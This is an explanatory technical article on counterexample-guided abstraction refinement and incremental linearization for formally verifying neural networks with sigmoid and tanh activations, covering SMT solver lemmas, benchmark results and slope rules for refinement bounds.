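# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement with incremental linearization for neural networks with sigmoid, tanh and other transcendental activations

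## What is being verified, and why are sigmoid and tanh harder than ReLU?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) with incremental linearization is a method for proving that a neural network behaves as required on every input in some region. It is meant for networks with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. A solver first checks a simplified version of the network, in which straight lines bound each activation function from above and below. If the solver finds a violation that the real network does not have, the method adds more lines at the point where the simplification was wrong, and the solver tries again.

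A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and adds constants, and then applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to each result. One such result with its activation is a neuron. Most verification research has dealt with a single activation function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sigmoid and tanh still matter in practice. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that most image generators use them in the output layer. Their generators have one sigmoid for every number in the image, or 784 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 3,072 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

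### The verification query

A classifier takes an image of a handwritten digit, scores each of the ten possible digits, and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose it labels an image x̄ as a 7. It is robust at x̄ if it also outputs 7 for every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x̄ by at most some small ε. The region of such images is infinite, so testing cannot check them all. The verification query is whether the classifier gives a different output for any image in the region.

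A solver needs the question as a formula. Wu and colleagues give each neuron two variables, v for its value before the activation and v̂ for its value after it, and join four groups of constraints:

affine layers ∧ activations ∧ input property ∧ ¬(output property)

The affine constraints are equations that tie each v to the v̂ values of the previous layer. The activation constraints have the form v̂ = ρ(v), where ρ is the activation function. In the digit example, the input property keeps each pixel within ε of its original value, and the negated output property requires some other digit to score at least as high as 7. If the solver finds values that satisfy the whole formula, the input values form a counterexample, an image that breaks robustness. If no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the property.

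Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, write out a query small enough to follow by hand. Their network has three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and computes

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃), f₃ = sigmoid(f₁ − f₂), y = 4·f₃.

The query is whether y can lie between 1 and 2. The formula is satisfiable because when all inputs are 0, both ReLU neurons output 0, the sigmoid of 0 is 1/2, and y = 2.

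Two words describe how far one can trust a verifier. It is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if it always ends with the right answer, given enough time. (Isac and colleagues use "sound" more strictly, for a verifier whose reported violations are also always real.)

### Straight pieces and curves

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and this makes exact verification possible. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network of three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers:

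ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0. Then the three terms are x₁ − x₂, x₂ and 0, and the network is the linear function x₁. Any other choice of signs also gives a linear function. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ such sign patterns, and within each pattern the query contains only linear constraints, which linear programming can decide. Because the number of patterns is finite, a verifier that checks them all is sound and complete, though it may be very slow, since the problem is NP-complete.

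Sigmoid and tanh have the formulas

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)).

Sigmoid climbs from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1, but they are the same curve at different scales. Dividing the top and bottom of the tanh formula by e^x gives (1 − e^(−2x)) / (1 + e^(−2x)), which equals 2 / (1 + e^(−2x)) − 1, and so

tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1.

Both curves bend upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right, so 0 is their inflection point, where the second derivative is zero and the slope is steepest. Wu and colleagues define an S-shaped function as one that is bounded and twice differentiable, never has a negative slope, and has exactly one inflection point. Their method works for any function that meets this definition.

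Splitting the input range into cases works badly on a sigmoid, because no finite number of cases makes it linear. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes a ReLU neuron whose input ranges from −4 to 4. The usual straight upper bound on that range overshoots the true value by 2 when the input is 0. Splitting the range at 0 removes the error, since the neuron is exactly linear on each side. A sigmoid split at 0 is still curved on both sides. On the interval from 0 to 1, the straight line between the ends of the curve misses it by up to about 0.007. Shorter pieces reduce this error but never eliminate it, because the sigmoid's second derivative is zero only at the single point 0, so no piece of the curve is straight.

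There may still be some cleverer algorithm that is sound and complete for these networks, but nobody has found one. The constraint y = sigmoid(x) says the same as (e^x + 1)·y = e^x. So an algorithm that could decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function would also settle every sigmoid query. Whether such an algorithm exists is a question of Alfred Tarski's that has stood open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues prove a converse as well: a sound and complete verifier for networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer activation called NLReLU, ln(ReLU(x) + 1), would answer Tarski's question. The trick is to build a logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

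sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

and once a formula can express logarithms it can express multiplication, because ln a + ln b = ln(a·b). The third term on the left is where NLReLU comes in. The converse depends on it, so the proof leaves open whether networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are easier.

The difficulty also seems specific to exact answers about deep networks. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and argues that loosening every constraint by a small tolerance δ makes it decidable at any depth.

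### Enclosing the curve between two lines

Most verifiers for smooth activations settle for less than exactness. Suppose the input x of a sigmoid lies between l and u. The true behaviour of the neuron is the stretch of curve y = sigmoid(x) over that interval. A linear relaxation replaces the curve by a region between two straight lines:

y ≤ a·x + b, y ≥ c·x + d, l ≤ x ≤ u.

The coefficients must keep the whole stretch of curve inside the region. The relaxed network then allows everything the real network does, and usually more, so it is called an abstraction or over-approximation. A solver that finds no violation in the abstraction has proved the property for the real network using linear constraints, which are much easier to reason about than exponentials.

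The values of l and u come from bound propagation, which computes ranges through the network layer by layer. In the network of Isac and colleagues, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and f₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does f₂. The input of the sigmoid then lies between −1 and 1, its output between 0.269 and 0.731, and y between about 1.08 and 2.92. These ranges alone prove that y never reaches 3. However, plain ranges don't capture how neurons depend on one another, so better tools also propagate linear bounds. DeepPoly, from Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, does this with rules for affine layers, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

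A slightly harder query on the same network is whether y can reach 2.1 when all three inputs are equal. In the real network it cannot, because equal inputs make both ReLU neurons 0, so the sigmoid receives 0 and y is exactly 2. The relaxation is too loose to prove this. On the interval from −1 to 1, let the upper bound be the tangent to the curve at its right end, (1, 0.731), where the slope is about 0.197, and let the lower bound be the parallel line through the left end. Both bounds are valid because the curve is flattest at the two ends of this interval. But at input 0 they allow any output from 0.466 to 0.534, while the real neuron outputs only 0.5. The solver can therefore choose f₃ = 0.53, which makes y = 2.12, and report the inputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as a violation.

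Running the real network on those inputs, a check known as replay, gives y = 2. The counterexample is therefore spurious, meaning that it violates the property in the abstraction but doesn't match the real network's behavior. A verifier that stops here can't prove the property, because the abstraction violates it, and can't refute it, because the counterexample is spurious. Wu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for S-shaped activations for this limitation, all of which abstract each curve once and have no further step when the proof fails.

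Bounding every curve closely from the start with many short segments can instead make the error arbitrarily small, but each extra segment adds cases for the solver, and a generator with 3,072 sigmoids has many curves to bound. Wu and colleagues tried such an encoding and found it much slower than adding segments only on demand. Most of the precision would be wasted if the proof depends on a few neurons.

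### The refinement loop

The idea of adding precision on demand is older than neural network verification. In 2000 Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* for hardware designs, which have finitely many states but too many to enumerate. They illustrate the problem with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. To save states, an abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. This property fails in the abstraction because the light can stay in "go" forever, which the real light cannot do. The remedy is to split the merged state and check again.

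They also tried the scheme on a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches, which two versions of an existing checker had failed to verify. Their program abstracted 144 variables, refined the model three times, and found a subtle error.

Wu and colleagues carry the loop over to S-shaped activations as three procedures:

1. *Abstract* builds a first over-approximation of the network. The ReLU neurons can stay as they are, and each sigmoid gets a pair of bounding lines.
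2. *Prove* hands the abstraction to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds no violation, the loop ends and the property is proved. Otherwise the verifier returns a counterexample, with a value for every variable in the formula.
3. *Refine* compares each sigmoid's output in the counterexample with the true value of the curve at that input. If all of them agree, the counterexample is real and the property is false. If some disagree, the procedure adds bounds that exclude the counterexample without cutting off any of the true curve, and the loop returns to *Prove*.

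In the query about equal inputs, the counterexample gives the sigmoid a value of 0.53 at input 0, where its true value is 0.5. Any new upper bound that touches the curve at (0, 0.5) forces y ≤ 2 whenever the inputs are equal, so the next call to *Prove* succeeds.

Soundness follows almost directly from the construction. Every model in the loop over-approximates the real network, so a proof on any of them carries over. Completeness is harder to guarantee. Clarke and colleagues could guarantee an answer for a large class of properties, but they had finitely many states to split, whereas a sigmoid has infinitely many points at which one might add a bound.

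Much of the literature on CEGAR for neural networks concerns abstractions that make the network smaller. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges pairs of ReLU neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's, and refines by splitting merged neurons. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) shows how coarse this can be. Merging the two hidden neurons of a tiny network raises its output on the input 20 from 680 to 1,400, so a true claim that the output is at most 800 fails in the abstraction. The paper therefore adjusts the property along with the network. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) also replaces some neurons with constants, and reports running 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the method of Elboher and colleagues.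 Li and colleagues call this family structural, and distinguish it from "dataflow" methods, which keep every neuron and tighten the numerical bounds on its values. Incremental linearization belongs with the dataflow methods, because it refines the set of lines around each curve and leaves the network's size unchanged. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier with a separate module for it. The main solver decides linear and piecewise-linear constraints by case analysis, and the CEGAR module runs on top of that solver and adds the bounds for sigmoid and tanh.

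## How does incremental linearization work in a general solver?

Incremental linearization comes from research on SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values make a logical formula true. In *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) extended an existing solver, MathSAT, to formulas with exponentials and sines. They presented this work at a conference in 2017 and intended it for control software, aircraft and railways rather than neural networks. They later gave a fuller account, with a proof of soundness and more experiments, in *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions* (2018).

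### The loop

MathSAT is good at linear arithmetic. It also handles uninterpreted functions, for which the solver may choose any outputs as long as equal inputs get equal outputs. To build the first abstraction, the algorithm replaces every exp(x) in the formula with f(x), where f is uninterpreted. If the argument is a longer expression, such as x + 2y, the algorithm first introduces a new variable z = x + 2y and then writes f(z).

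Take the formula

x ≥ 2 and exp(x) ≤ 5.

The formula x ≥ 2 and exp(x) ≤ 5 has no solution, because exp(2) is already about 7.39. Its abstraction replaces exp with an unspecified function f, giving x ≥ 2 and f(x) ≤ 5, which has many solutions. The solver might return x = 2, f(2) = 3 as a model, meaning a choice of values that makes the abstraction true. The algorithm then follows the refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues. It compares each value of f in the model with the true value of the exponential. If some value is wrong, it adds linear constraints, called lemmas, that hold for the true exponential but not for this model, and solves the abstraction again. If no value is detectably wrong, it tests whether a true solution exists, and refines further if the test fails.

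The true exponential satisfies every lemma, so the formula remains an over-approximation and the loop is sound. Cimatti and colleagues do not claim the loop always ends and assume the user stops it after some budget of time, memory or rounds.

### Comparing fractions with an irrational number

The linear solver computes with exact fractions, so both x and f(x) are rational in every model. But exp(x) is irrational for every rational x except 0, so testing whether f(x) equals exp(x) exactly would reject every model in which x is not 0. Rounding exp(x) to a nearby fraction isn't safe either, because a line through the rounded point might cut across the curve, and the resulting lemma would then exclude true solutions.

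The algorithm instead encloses exp(x) between two fractions, which it gets from the Taylor polynomials of the exponential around 0:

Pₙ(x) = 1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!

For positive x, every term that Pₙ leaves out is positive, so Pₙ(x) is a lower bound. For the upper bound, Taylor's theorem gives the size of the missing part as exp(c)·xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!, for some unknown c between 0 and x. Since exp(c) is at most exp(x),

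exp(x) ≤ Pₙ(x) + exp(x)·xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

and solving for exp(x) gives

exp(x) ≤ Pₙ(x) / (1 − xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!).

This holds once n is large enough to make the denominator positive. With x = 1 and n = 4, the two bounds are 65/24 ≈ 2.708 and 325/119 ≈ 2.731, and the true value 2.718… lies between them. For negative x, the polynomials of odd degree lie below the curve and those of even degree lie above it. At x = −1, degrees 3 and 4 give 1/3 and 3/8, and the true value, about 0.368, lies between them.

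The algorithm raises n until the two bounds differ by no more than a tolerance ε. A model value outside these bounds is certainly wrong. If all the values fall inside their bounds and the solver still cannot show that a true solution exists, it divides ε by ten and compares again.

### Tangents and secants

Once the algorithm has found a wrong value, it needs a line that separates the spurious point from the curve. A tangent touches the curve at one point, and a secant passes through two points of it. Which one works depends on the concavity of the curve at that input (whether it bends upwards or downwards) and on the side of the curve on which the spurious point lies:

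| | Spurious point below the curve | Spurious point above the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Curve bends upwards | tangent, as a lower bound | two secants, as upper bounds |
| Curve bends downwards | two secants, as lower bounds | tangent, as an upper bound |

A curve that bends upwards lies above all its tangents, so a tangent can cut off only points below the curve. Cutting off a point above the curve requires a line that lies above it, and a secant does so only between its end points. The algorithm therefore draws one secant to the left of the model's input and one to the right, and both meet, or nearly meet, the curve at that input.

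The exponential bends upwards everywhere, so only the first row of the table applies to it. In the model x = 2, f(2) = 3, the point lies below the curve, and the algorithm draws a tangent. It can't use the tangent to exp itself, whose coefficients are irrational, so it uses the tangent to a lower polynomial. At x = 2 the polynomial of degree 7 has the value 155/21 ≈ 7.381 and the slope 331/45 ≈ 7.356, both slightly less than exp(2) ≈ 7.389. This yields the lemma that Cimatti and colleagues give as their example:

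f(x) > 155/21 + (331/45)·(x − 2).

At x = 2 the lemma requires f(2) > 7.38, which excludes the model. Since the right-hand side grows with x, the lemma also requires f(x) > 7.38 for every larger x, which contradicts f(x) ≤ 5. The next call to the linear solver therefore finds no solution, so one refinement is enough to decide the formula. The bound is weaker further from the point of contact. At x = 3 it only requires f(3) > 14.74, while exp(3) is about 20.09.

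For a secant, take the formula 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and exp(x) ≥ 4, which also has no solution. Suppose the solver returns x = 1, f(1) = 5. This point lies above the curve, so the algorithm needs one more point on each side of 1. Say that it has 0 and 2 from earlier rounds. The upper bounds on exp at 0, 1 and 2, rounded up to two decimals, are 1, 2.72 and 7.43, and the lines between them give two lemmas:

if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then f(x) ≤ 1 + 1.72·x

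if 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, then f(x) ≤ 2.72 + 4.71·(x − 1).

Rounding up is safe here because a line segment between two points above an upward-bending curve stays above the curve. Each lemma allows a value of at most 2.72 at x = 1. The first allows at most 2.72 on the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the formula has no solution.

The first secant still leaves some slack in the middle, since it permits values up to 1.86 at x = 0.5, while exp(0.5) is about 1.65. If another formula led the solver to a model with f(0.5) = 1.8, the algorithm would add two shorter secants, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. It stores its earlier secant points so that it can use them as endpoints. Other points would also work if the curve's concavity doesn't change between them, but reusing old ones adds fewer constraints.

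Sine is harder to handle because it switches between convex and concave at every multiple of π. The solver must determine which it is at the model's input, and this depends on where the input falls within a period of length 2π. Cimatti and colleagues give each sine a second input variable, restricted to the range from −π to π, and add lemmas that tie it to the original input shifted by whole periods. Because π is irrational, they represent it by a variable between 333/106 and 355/113. Within the restricted range, sine is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the solver only needs to check the sign. The bound from a tangent at a positive input applies only between 0 and π, since the tangent might cross the curve elsewhere. Sigmoid and tanh also change from convex to concave at 0, but they aren't periodic, so they need no approximation of π.

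### Cheaper lemmas and smaller fractions

Many wrong models break some very simple property of the exponential, and the solver can exclude them without computing a tangent. The algorithm has a stock of such properties:

- f(x) is always positive.
- f(x) equals 1 when x = 0, is below 1 for negative x, and is above 1 for positive x.
- f(x) > x + 1 whenever x is not 0. (This is the tangent at 0.)

The conference version adds all of these properties to the first abstraction. The journal version adds a property only when a model violates it, and draws tangents and secants only for models that satisfy all three. The model x = 2, f(2) = 3 would violate the third property because 3 is not greater than 2 + 1, whereas f(2) = 4 would satisfy all three and require the tangent. The value f(1) = 5 also satisfies them, because none of the three limits f(x) from above when x is positive.

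A further lemma concerns pairs of exponentials. Suppose a formula contains exp(x) and exp(y), and the model has x = 1, y = 2, f(1) = 5 and f(2) = 4. Both values may be possible on their own as far as the current bounds go, but the exponential never decreases. The algorithm then adds

x < y exactly when f(x) < f(y).

This monotonicity lemma contains no numbers from the model and holds for all values of x and y, so it excludes far more than the pair that prompted it.

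Exact fractions can become unwieldy. If a model contains x = 333/1000, substituting it into a polynomial of degree 7 can produce a denominator of 1000⁷·7!, which has 25 digits, and the linear solver must use such numbers in its later steps. Cimatti and colleagues reduce the problem with continued fractions, a standard way to find simple fractions close to a given number. Here 1/3 would replace 333/1000, and the denominator would be at most 3⁷·7!, or about 11 million. A lemma at 1/3 is just as valid as one at 333/1000, but it may fail to exclude the model. The algorithm therefore permits finer approximations in later rounds, up to the original number if necessary.

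The number of lemmas to add in each round is also a choice. A single lemma is enough to exclude a model, but MathSAT adds every lemma that the model violates. Cimatti and colleagues left other strategies for later work, though they report that redundant lemmas can hurt performance in the long run. When they use the method to verify systems that evolve over time, they keep only the lemmas that the solver needed to exclude the current counterexample.

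### The experiments of 2017

Cimatti and colleagues tested MathSAT on 2,512 benchmarks from three families, with limits of 1,000 seconds and 6 GB of memory for each benchmark. The first family had 887 formulas from bounded model checking, which checks whether a system can reach a bad state within a fixed number of steps. Many of these systems mixed discrete switching with continuous motion. The second had 681 true mathematical inequalities from the collection of the theorem prover MetiTarski. The remaining 944 benchmarks came with dReal, a solver that narrows intervals of possible values rather than adding lines.

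These are the numbers of definite answers:

| | Model checking (887) | Mathematical (681) | dReal's collection (944) | All (2,512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 625 | 210 | 71 | 906 |
| dReal | 392 | 285 | 102 | 779 |
| MetiTarski | not applicable | 530 | not applicable | – |

MathSAT solved 127 more benchmarks than dReal, the best of its competitors. This lead comes entirely from the model-checking benchmarks. dReal solved more in both of the other families, so a different mix of benchmarks could have reversed the order. The count also leaves out dReal's many "maybe satisfiable" answers, which mean only that a slightly loosened formula may have a solution. dReal gave this answer on 316 of the mathematical problems, and other solvers showed that at least 253 of those have no solution.

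MetiTarski solved 530 of the mathematical problems, about two and a half times as many as MathSAT's 210. It replaces each transcendental function with ready-made polynomial or rational bounds, which follow a curve much more closely than a few lines can, and passes the result to a solver for polynomial arithmetic. But its documentation says it is ineffective beyond about ten real variables, and the model-checking formulas have tens of them, along with Boolean variables, which it doesn't support.

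MathSAT did poorly on dReal's collection because it has only exp and sine built in and must express logarithms, cosines and the other functions through them. When Cimatti and colleagues gave dReal the same rewritten formulas, its score fell from 102 to 44. On the 96 formulas that originally contained only exp and sine, MathSAT solved 42 and dReal 17. Rewriting a sigmoid this way would also make the problem harder, because the solver would have to approximate a product as well as an exponential for every neuron. This is a good reason for a neural network verifier to bound the sigmoid directly.

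The journal paper suggests that this simple method does well on model checking because the nonlinear part of many practical systems is small, and even where it isn't, a few lines may be enough to prove the property. The paper's results on 11,354 benchmarks with polynomials but no transcendental functions fit this explanation. MathSAT showed that 5,338 formulas had no solution, more than Z3 (5,039) and Yices (5,057), which use exact methods for polynomials. But it found solutions for only 3,514 formulas, against 4,883 for Z3. MathSAT's strength is more useful for verification, where showing that a formula has no solution proves the property.

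In 2017, no single solver came close to solving all the benchmarks. MathSAT solved 906 (36%), and the solvers together solved 1,353. Cimatti and colleagues concluded that combining linearization with interval methods might work well.

### What followed

The solver cvc5 now implements incremental linearization for transcendental functions as well. More recent work has kept the refinement loop but changed the form of the lemmas.

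In *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics*, Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) replace straight lines with polynomials of higher degree. Their abstraction can contain any polynomial constraint, which makes it harder to solve, but each lemma is designed to be accurate over an interval of width at least 2, whereas a tangent is accurate only near its point of contact. They use Taylor polynomials for sine. No polynomial stays above the exponential everywhere, so they use Padé approximants, which are ratios of two polynomials, for its upper bounds.

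The program Yices-TRA searches using MCSAT (model-constructing satisfiability), which assigns values to variables one at a time and checks each constraint as soon as all its variables have values. If a constraint fails, MCSAT learns a new clause that explains the failure, and backtracks. When checking constraints, Yices-TRA adds a new lemma if the chosen values satisfy the polynomial abstraction but not the actual exponential or sine. It can also return some irrational solutions, such as √2, which a linear solver cannot represent.

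Gallego-Hernández and colleagues ran Yices-TRA on the same 2,512 benchmarks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each but with no memory limit. With a fixed tolerance of 0.001, it found true solutions for 101 formulas and showed that 954 had none. For another 230, it could only report a solution within the tolerance. It gave definite answers for 218 benchmarks that current versions of MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal all failed to settle.

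The comparison with MathSAT is closer than these totals suggest. Yices-TRA was far ahead on formulas without a solution when the time limit was short, such as below 10 seconds. By 1,000 seconds, MathSAT had nearly caught up, trailing by 44 formulas. The paper interprets this as a sign that linear lemmas converge more slowly but might scale better. Better scaling would matter for neural networks, which have many more curves than most of these benchmarks, but the experiment didn't include any networks.

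In *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026) also use straight lines but choose them differently. Their formulas contain integers, products and powers, but no transcendental functions. When a model has a wrong value for xᵏ at x = v, their solver adds bounds based on the line vᵏ⁻¹·x, which passes through the origin and the true point (v, vᵏ).

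One of their examples shows a complete run. The formula is x² ≤ x and x ≥ 2. The abstraction replaces x² with a new variable p, which leaves p ≤ x and x ≥ 2, and the linear solver returns x = 2, p = 1. The true square is 4, so the algorithm adds the lemma

if x ≥ 2, then p ≥ 2x.

Now 2x ≤ p ≤ x, which forces x ≤ 0 and contradicts x ≥ 2. The second call to the linear solver therefore returns unsat, and the run ends.

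Dančo and colleagues compared their solver, qfn2l, with four others on 25,444 benchmarks, with a limit of 180 seconds. Its best configuration solved 14,086, compared with 19,205 for Z3, 16,377 for MathSAT, 15,853 for Yices and 12,996 for cvc5. MathSAT's advantage over qfn2l came entirely from formulas with a solution. On formulas without one, qfn2l solved 5,709 and MathSAT 5,200. The researchers attribute much of the gap on formulas with a solution to techniques such as encoding small integers as bits, which can find small solutions directly.

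The new bounds helped most on a family of 1,100 number-theoretic problems, many of which ask for three cubes with a given sum. qfn2l solved 586 of them, and no other solver solved more than MathSAT's 171. For x³ + y³ + z³ = 79, qfn2l found −19, 35 and −33 in about 20 seconds, while the other four solvers ran out of time. The choice of lines can therefore matter a great deal, even when the refinement loop stays the same.

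Qfn2l replaces each power or product with its own plain variable rather than an uninterpreted function, so the abstraction does not ensure that equal inputs give equal outputs. The solver can add this requirement as a lemma when a model violates it, but Dančo and colleagues found such violations rare, and checking for them reduced the number of solved benchmarks by about 1,600. The neural network queries of Wu and colleagues also use no function symbols.

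## How is a refinement step built for a sigmoid or tanh neuron?

Wu and colleagues reuse the tangents and secants of Cimatti and colleagues, but a neural network verifier allows a simpler construction. Bound propagation gives a range from l to u for the input of every sigmoid, so a secant can run to the end of that range and the algorithm doesn't need to store earlier points. The verifier also accepts piecewise-linear constraints, so a single refinement can have one slope to the left of the counterexample and another to the right. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents the same algorithm and lemmas.

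### From the first abstraction to a counterexample

The networks consist of an image generator joined to a classifier. The generator takes an image and a short list of numbers z, and changes the image in a realistic way, for example by adding fog. Its last layer of sigmoids outputs the changed image, which the classifier then labels. All the hidden neurons are ReLUs. The query is whether any z within a distance δ of zero leads to a wrong label.

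Wu and colleagues' *Abstract* procedure uses DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related bound propagation methods, to get the two initial lines that bound each sigmoid. Any other sound abstraction would also work.

*Prove* uses the verifier Marabou, but another verifier could replace it if it accepts piecewise-linear constraints and returns counterexamples. A counterexample gives each sigmoid a point (p, q), where p is the value of its input v and q is the value of its output v̂. If q differs from ρ(p) for any sigmoid, *Refine* has to exclude the counterexample.

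### A bent line through the curve

The central lemma states that two line segments are always enough. Let ρ be an S-shaped function, let p lie between l and u, and let q differ from ρ(p). Then there is a function h made of two straight segments that meet at (p, ρ(p)), and h separates the point (p, q) from the whole stretch of curve between l and u. It has the form

h(x) = ρ(p) + β·(x − p) if x ≤ p,

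h(x) = ρ(p) + γ·(x − p) if x > p.

The algorithm adds the upper bound v̂ ≤ h(v) if the spurious point (p, q) lies above the curve, and the lower bound v̂ ≥ h(v) if it lies below. Either bound excludes the point, because h(p) = ρ(p) and q is on the wrong side of that value.

The query about equal inputs shows why the line has to bend. There the sigmoid's input ranged from −1 to 1, and the counterexample gave it the value 0.53 at input 0, where the true value is 0.5. The new upper bound should pass through (0, 0.5). To the right of 0 its slope must be at least 0.25, the slope of the curve at 0, or the curve would climb above it. To the left of 0 its slope can be at most about 0.231, or it would pass below the curve at −1. No single slope meets both conditions, but two slopes do:

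v̂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.231·v if v ≤ 0,

v̂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.25·v if v > 0.

A straight upper bound that doesn't touch the curve at input 0 could also exclude the value 0.53. But every valid straight upper bound is at least about 0.505 at that input, so the solver could still return 0.504 there, and adding more straight lines would never exclude that value.

The same construction works for tanh. Since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, every slope is four times as large as for sigmoid, on an input range half as wide. For a tanh neuron with inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 and a spurious value above the curve at 0, the slopes are 0.924 and 1.

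Because of the bend, the region under the bound above is not convex. A set of linear constraints cannot describe it, so the verifier has to treat v ≤ 0 and v > 0 as separate cases. The same is true of every refinement in which β and γ differ. The verifier must therefore support piecewise-linear constraints, and adding many bounds at once can slow it down.

### Choosing the slopes

A sound bound must not cross the curve between l and u, and it should stay as close to the curve as possible to be useful. The slopes that achieve this depend on where p and the range lie relative to the inflection point η, which is 0 for sigmoid and tanh. The curve bends upwards to the left of η and downwards to the right.

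The slope of the secant from a to b is S(a, b) = (ρ(b) − ρ(a)) / (b − a), and μ is the smaller of ρ′(l) and ρ′(u), the slopes of the curve at the two ends of the range. An S-shaped curve gets steeper up to η and flatter after it, so its slope between l and u is never less than μ.

For a spurious point below the curve, the algorithm adds a lower bound with these slopes:

| Range of inputs | Position of p | β, left of p | γ, right of p |
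|---|---|---|---|
| contains η | left of η | ρ′(p) | μ |
| contains η | at η | ρ′(η) | S(η, u) |
| contains η | right of η | (ρ(p) − ρ(l) − μ·(η − l)) / (p − η) | S(p, u) |
| right of η | anywhere | S(l, p) | S(p, u) |
| left of η | anywhere | ρ′(p) | ρ′(p) |

For a spurious point above the curve, it adds an upper bound:

| Range of inputs | Position of p | β, left of p | γ, right of p |
|---|---|---|---|
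| contains η | left of η | S(l, p) | (ρ(u) − μ·(u − η) − ρ(p)) / (η − p) |
| contains η | at η | S(l, η) | ρ′(η) |
| contains η | right of η | μ | ρ′(p) |
| right of η | anywhere | ρ′(p) | ρ′(p) |
| left of η | anywhere | S(l, p) | S(p, u) |

The upper bounds mirror the lower ones because rotating the graph of an S-shaped function by half a turn swaps left with right and above with below, and the result is still S-shaped. The bound in the query about equal inputs comes from the second row of the upper-bound table, with left slope S(−1, 0) ≈ 0.231 and right slope ρ′(0) = 0.25.

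When the whole range lies on one side of η, the rules of Cimatti and colleagues for a curve with fixed concavity apply. Where those rules use a tangent, β equals γ and the verifier has no extra case to check.

### Why the bounds are sound

**A tangent.** Suppose that the whole range lies to the left of η and the spurious point is below the curve. By Taylor's theorem, for every x in the range there is some c between p and x such that

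ρ(x) = ρ(p) + ρ′(p)·(x − p) + ½·ρ″(c)·(x − p)².

The first two terms on the right-hand side are the tangent. The last term is never negative, because the second derivative is never negative to the left of η. The curve therefore stays on or above the tangent over the whole range, so the lower bound removes no points on the curve.

Now suppose that the range lies to the right of η, again with a spurious point below the curve. Between p and u, the secant joining them never rises above the curve. To prove this, let d(x) be the height of the curve above the secant. Since d is zero at both p and u, to be negative in between it would have to fall and then rise, so its slope would have to increase. But the secant is straight, so d has the same second derivative as ρ, which is never positive to the right of η. The slope of d therefore never increases, and d can't be negative. The same argument covers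 the secant from l to p.

If p lies to the left of η and u lies to the right, the curve bends upwards after p and then downwards, so neither of the two arguments covers the whole stretch from p to u. The algorithm therefore uses a line with the cautious slope μ. The line and the curve meet at p, and the curve is everywhere at least as steep as the line, so the line stays on or below the curve from p to u.

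The remaining case is the left slope when p lies to the right of η. The algorithm first finds a point T at x = η that is certainly not above the curve. It follows the line with slope μ from (l, ρ(l)) to x = η, so T has height ρ(l) + μ·(η − l). The left segment of h is the line through T and (p, ρ(p)). Between η and p, this line stays on or below the secant from η to p, which is below the curve. Moving left from η, the line through T drops at least as fast as the line with slope μ, which the curve never goes below.

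These arguments show that each added bound keeps every assignment that obeys the real network, so by induction the abstraction stays sound after any number of refinements. They assume that ρ(p) is exact, but a computer rounds it. If it rounds down, an upper bound through the rounded point falls slightly below the true value at p and excludes it. Cimatti and colleagues allow for rounding by computing their lines from fractions on the safe side of the curve, but Wu and colleagues do not account for it in their lemma.

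### An error in the published slopes

For the detour case, the tables above follow the proof in Wu and colleagues' appendix. Their table of slopes uses ρ′(l) instead of μ for the lower bound and ρ′(u) instead of μ for the mirrored upper bound, but these versions are not always sound.

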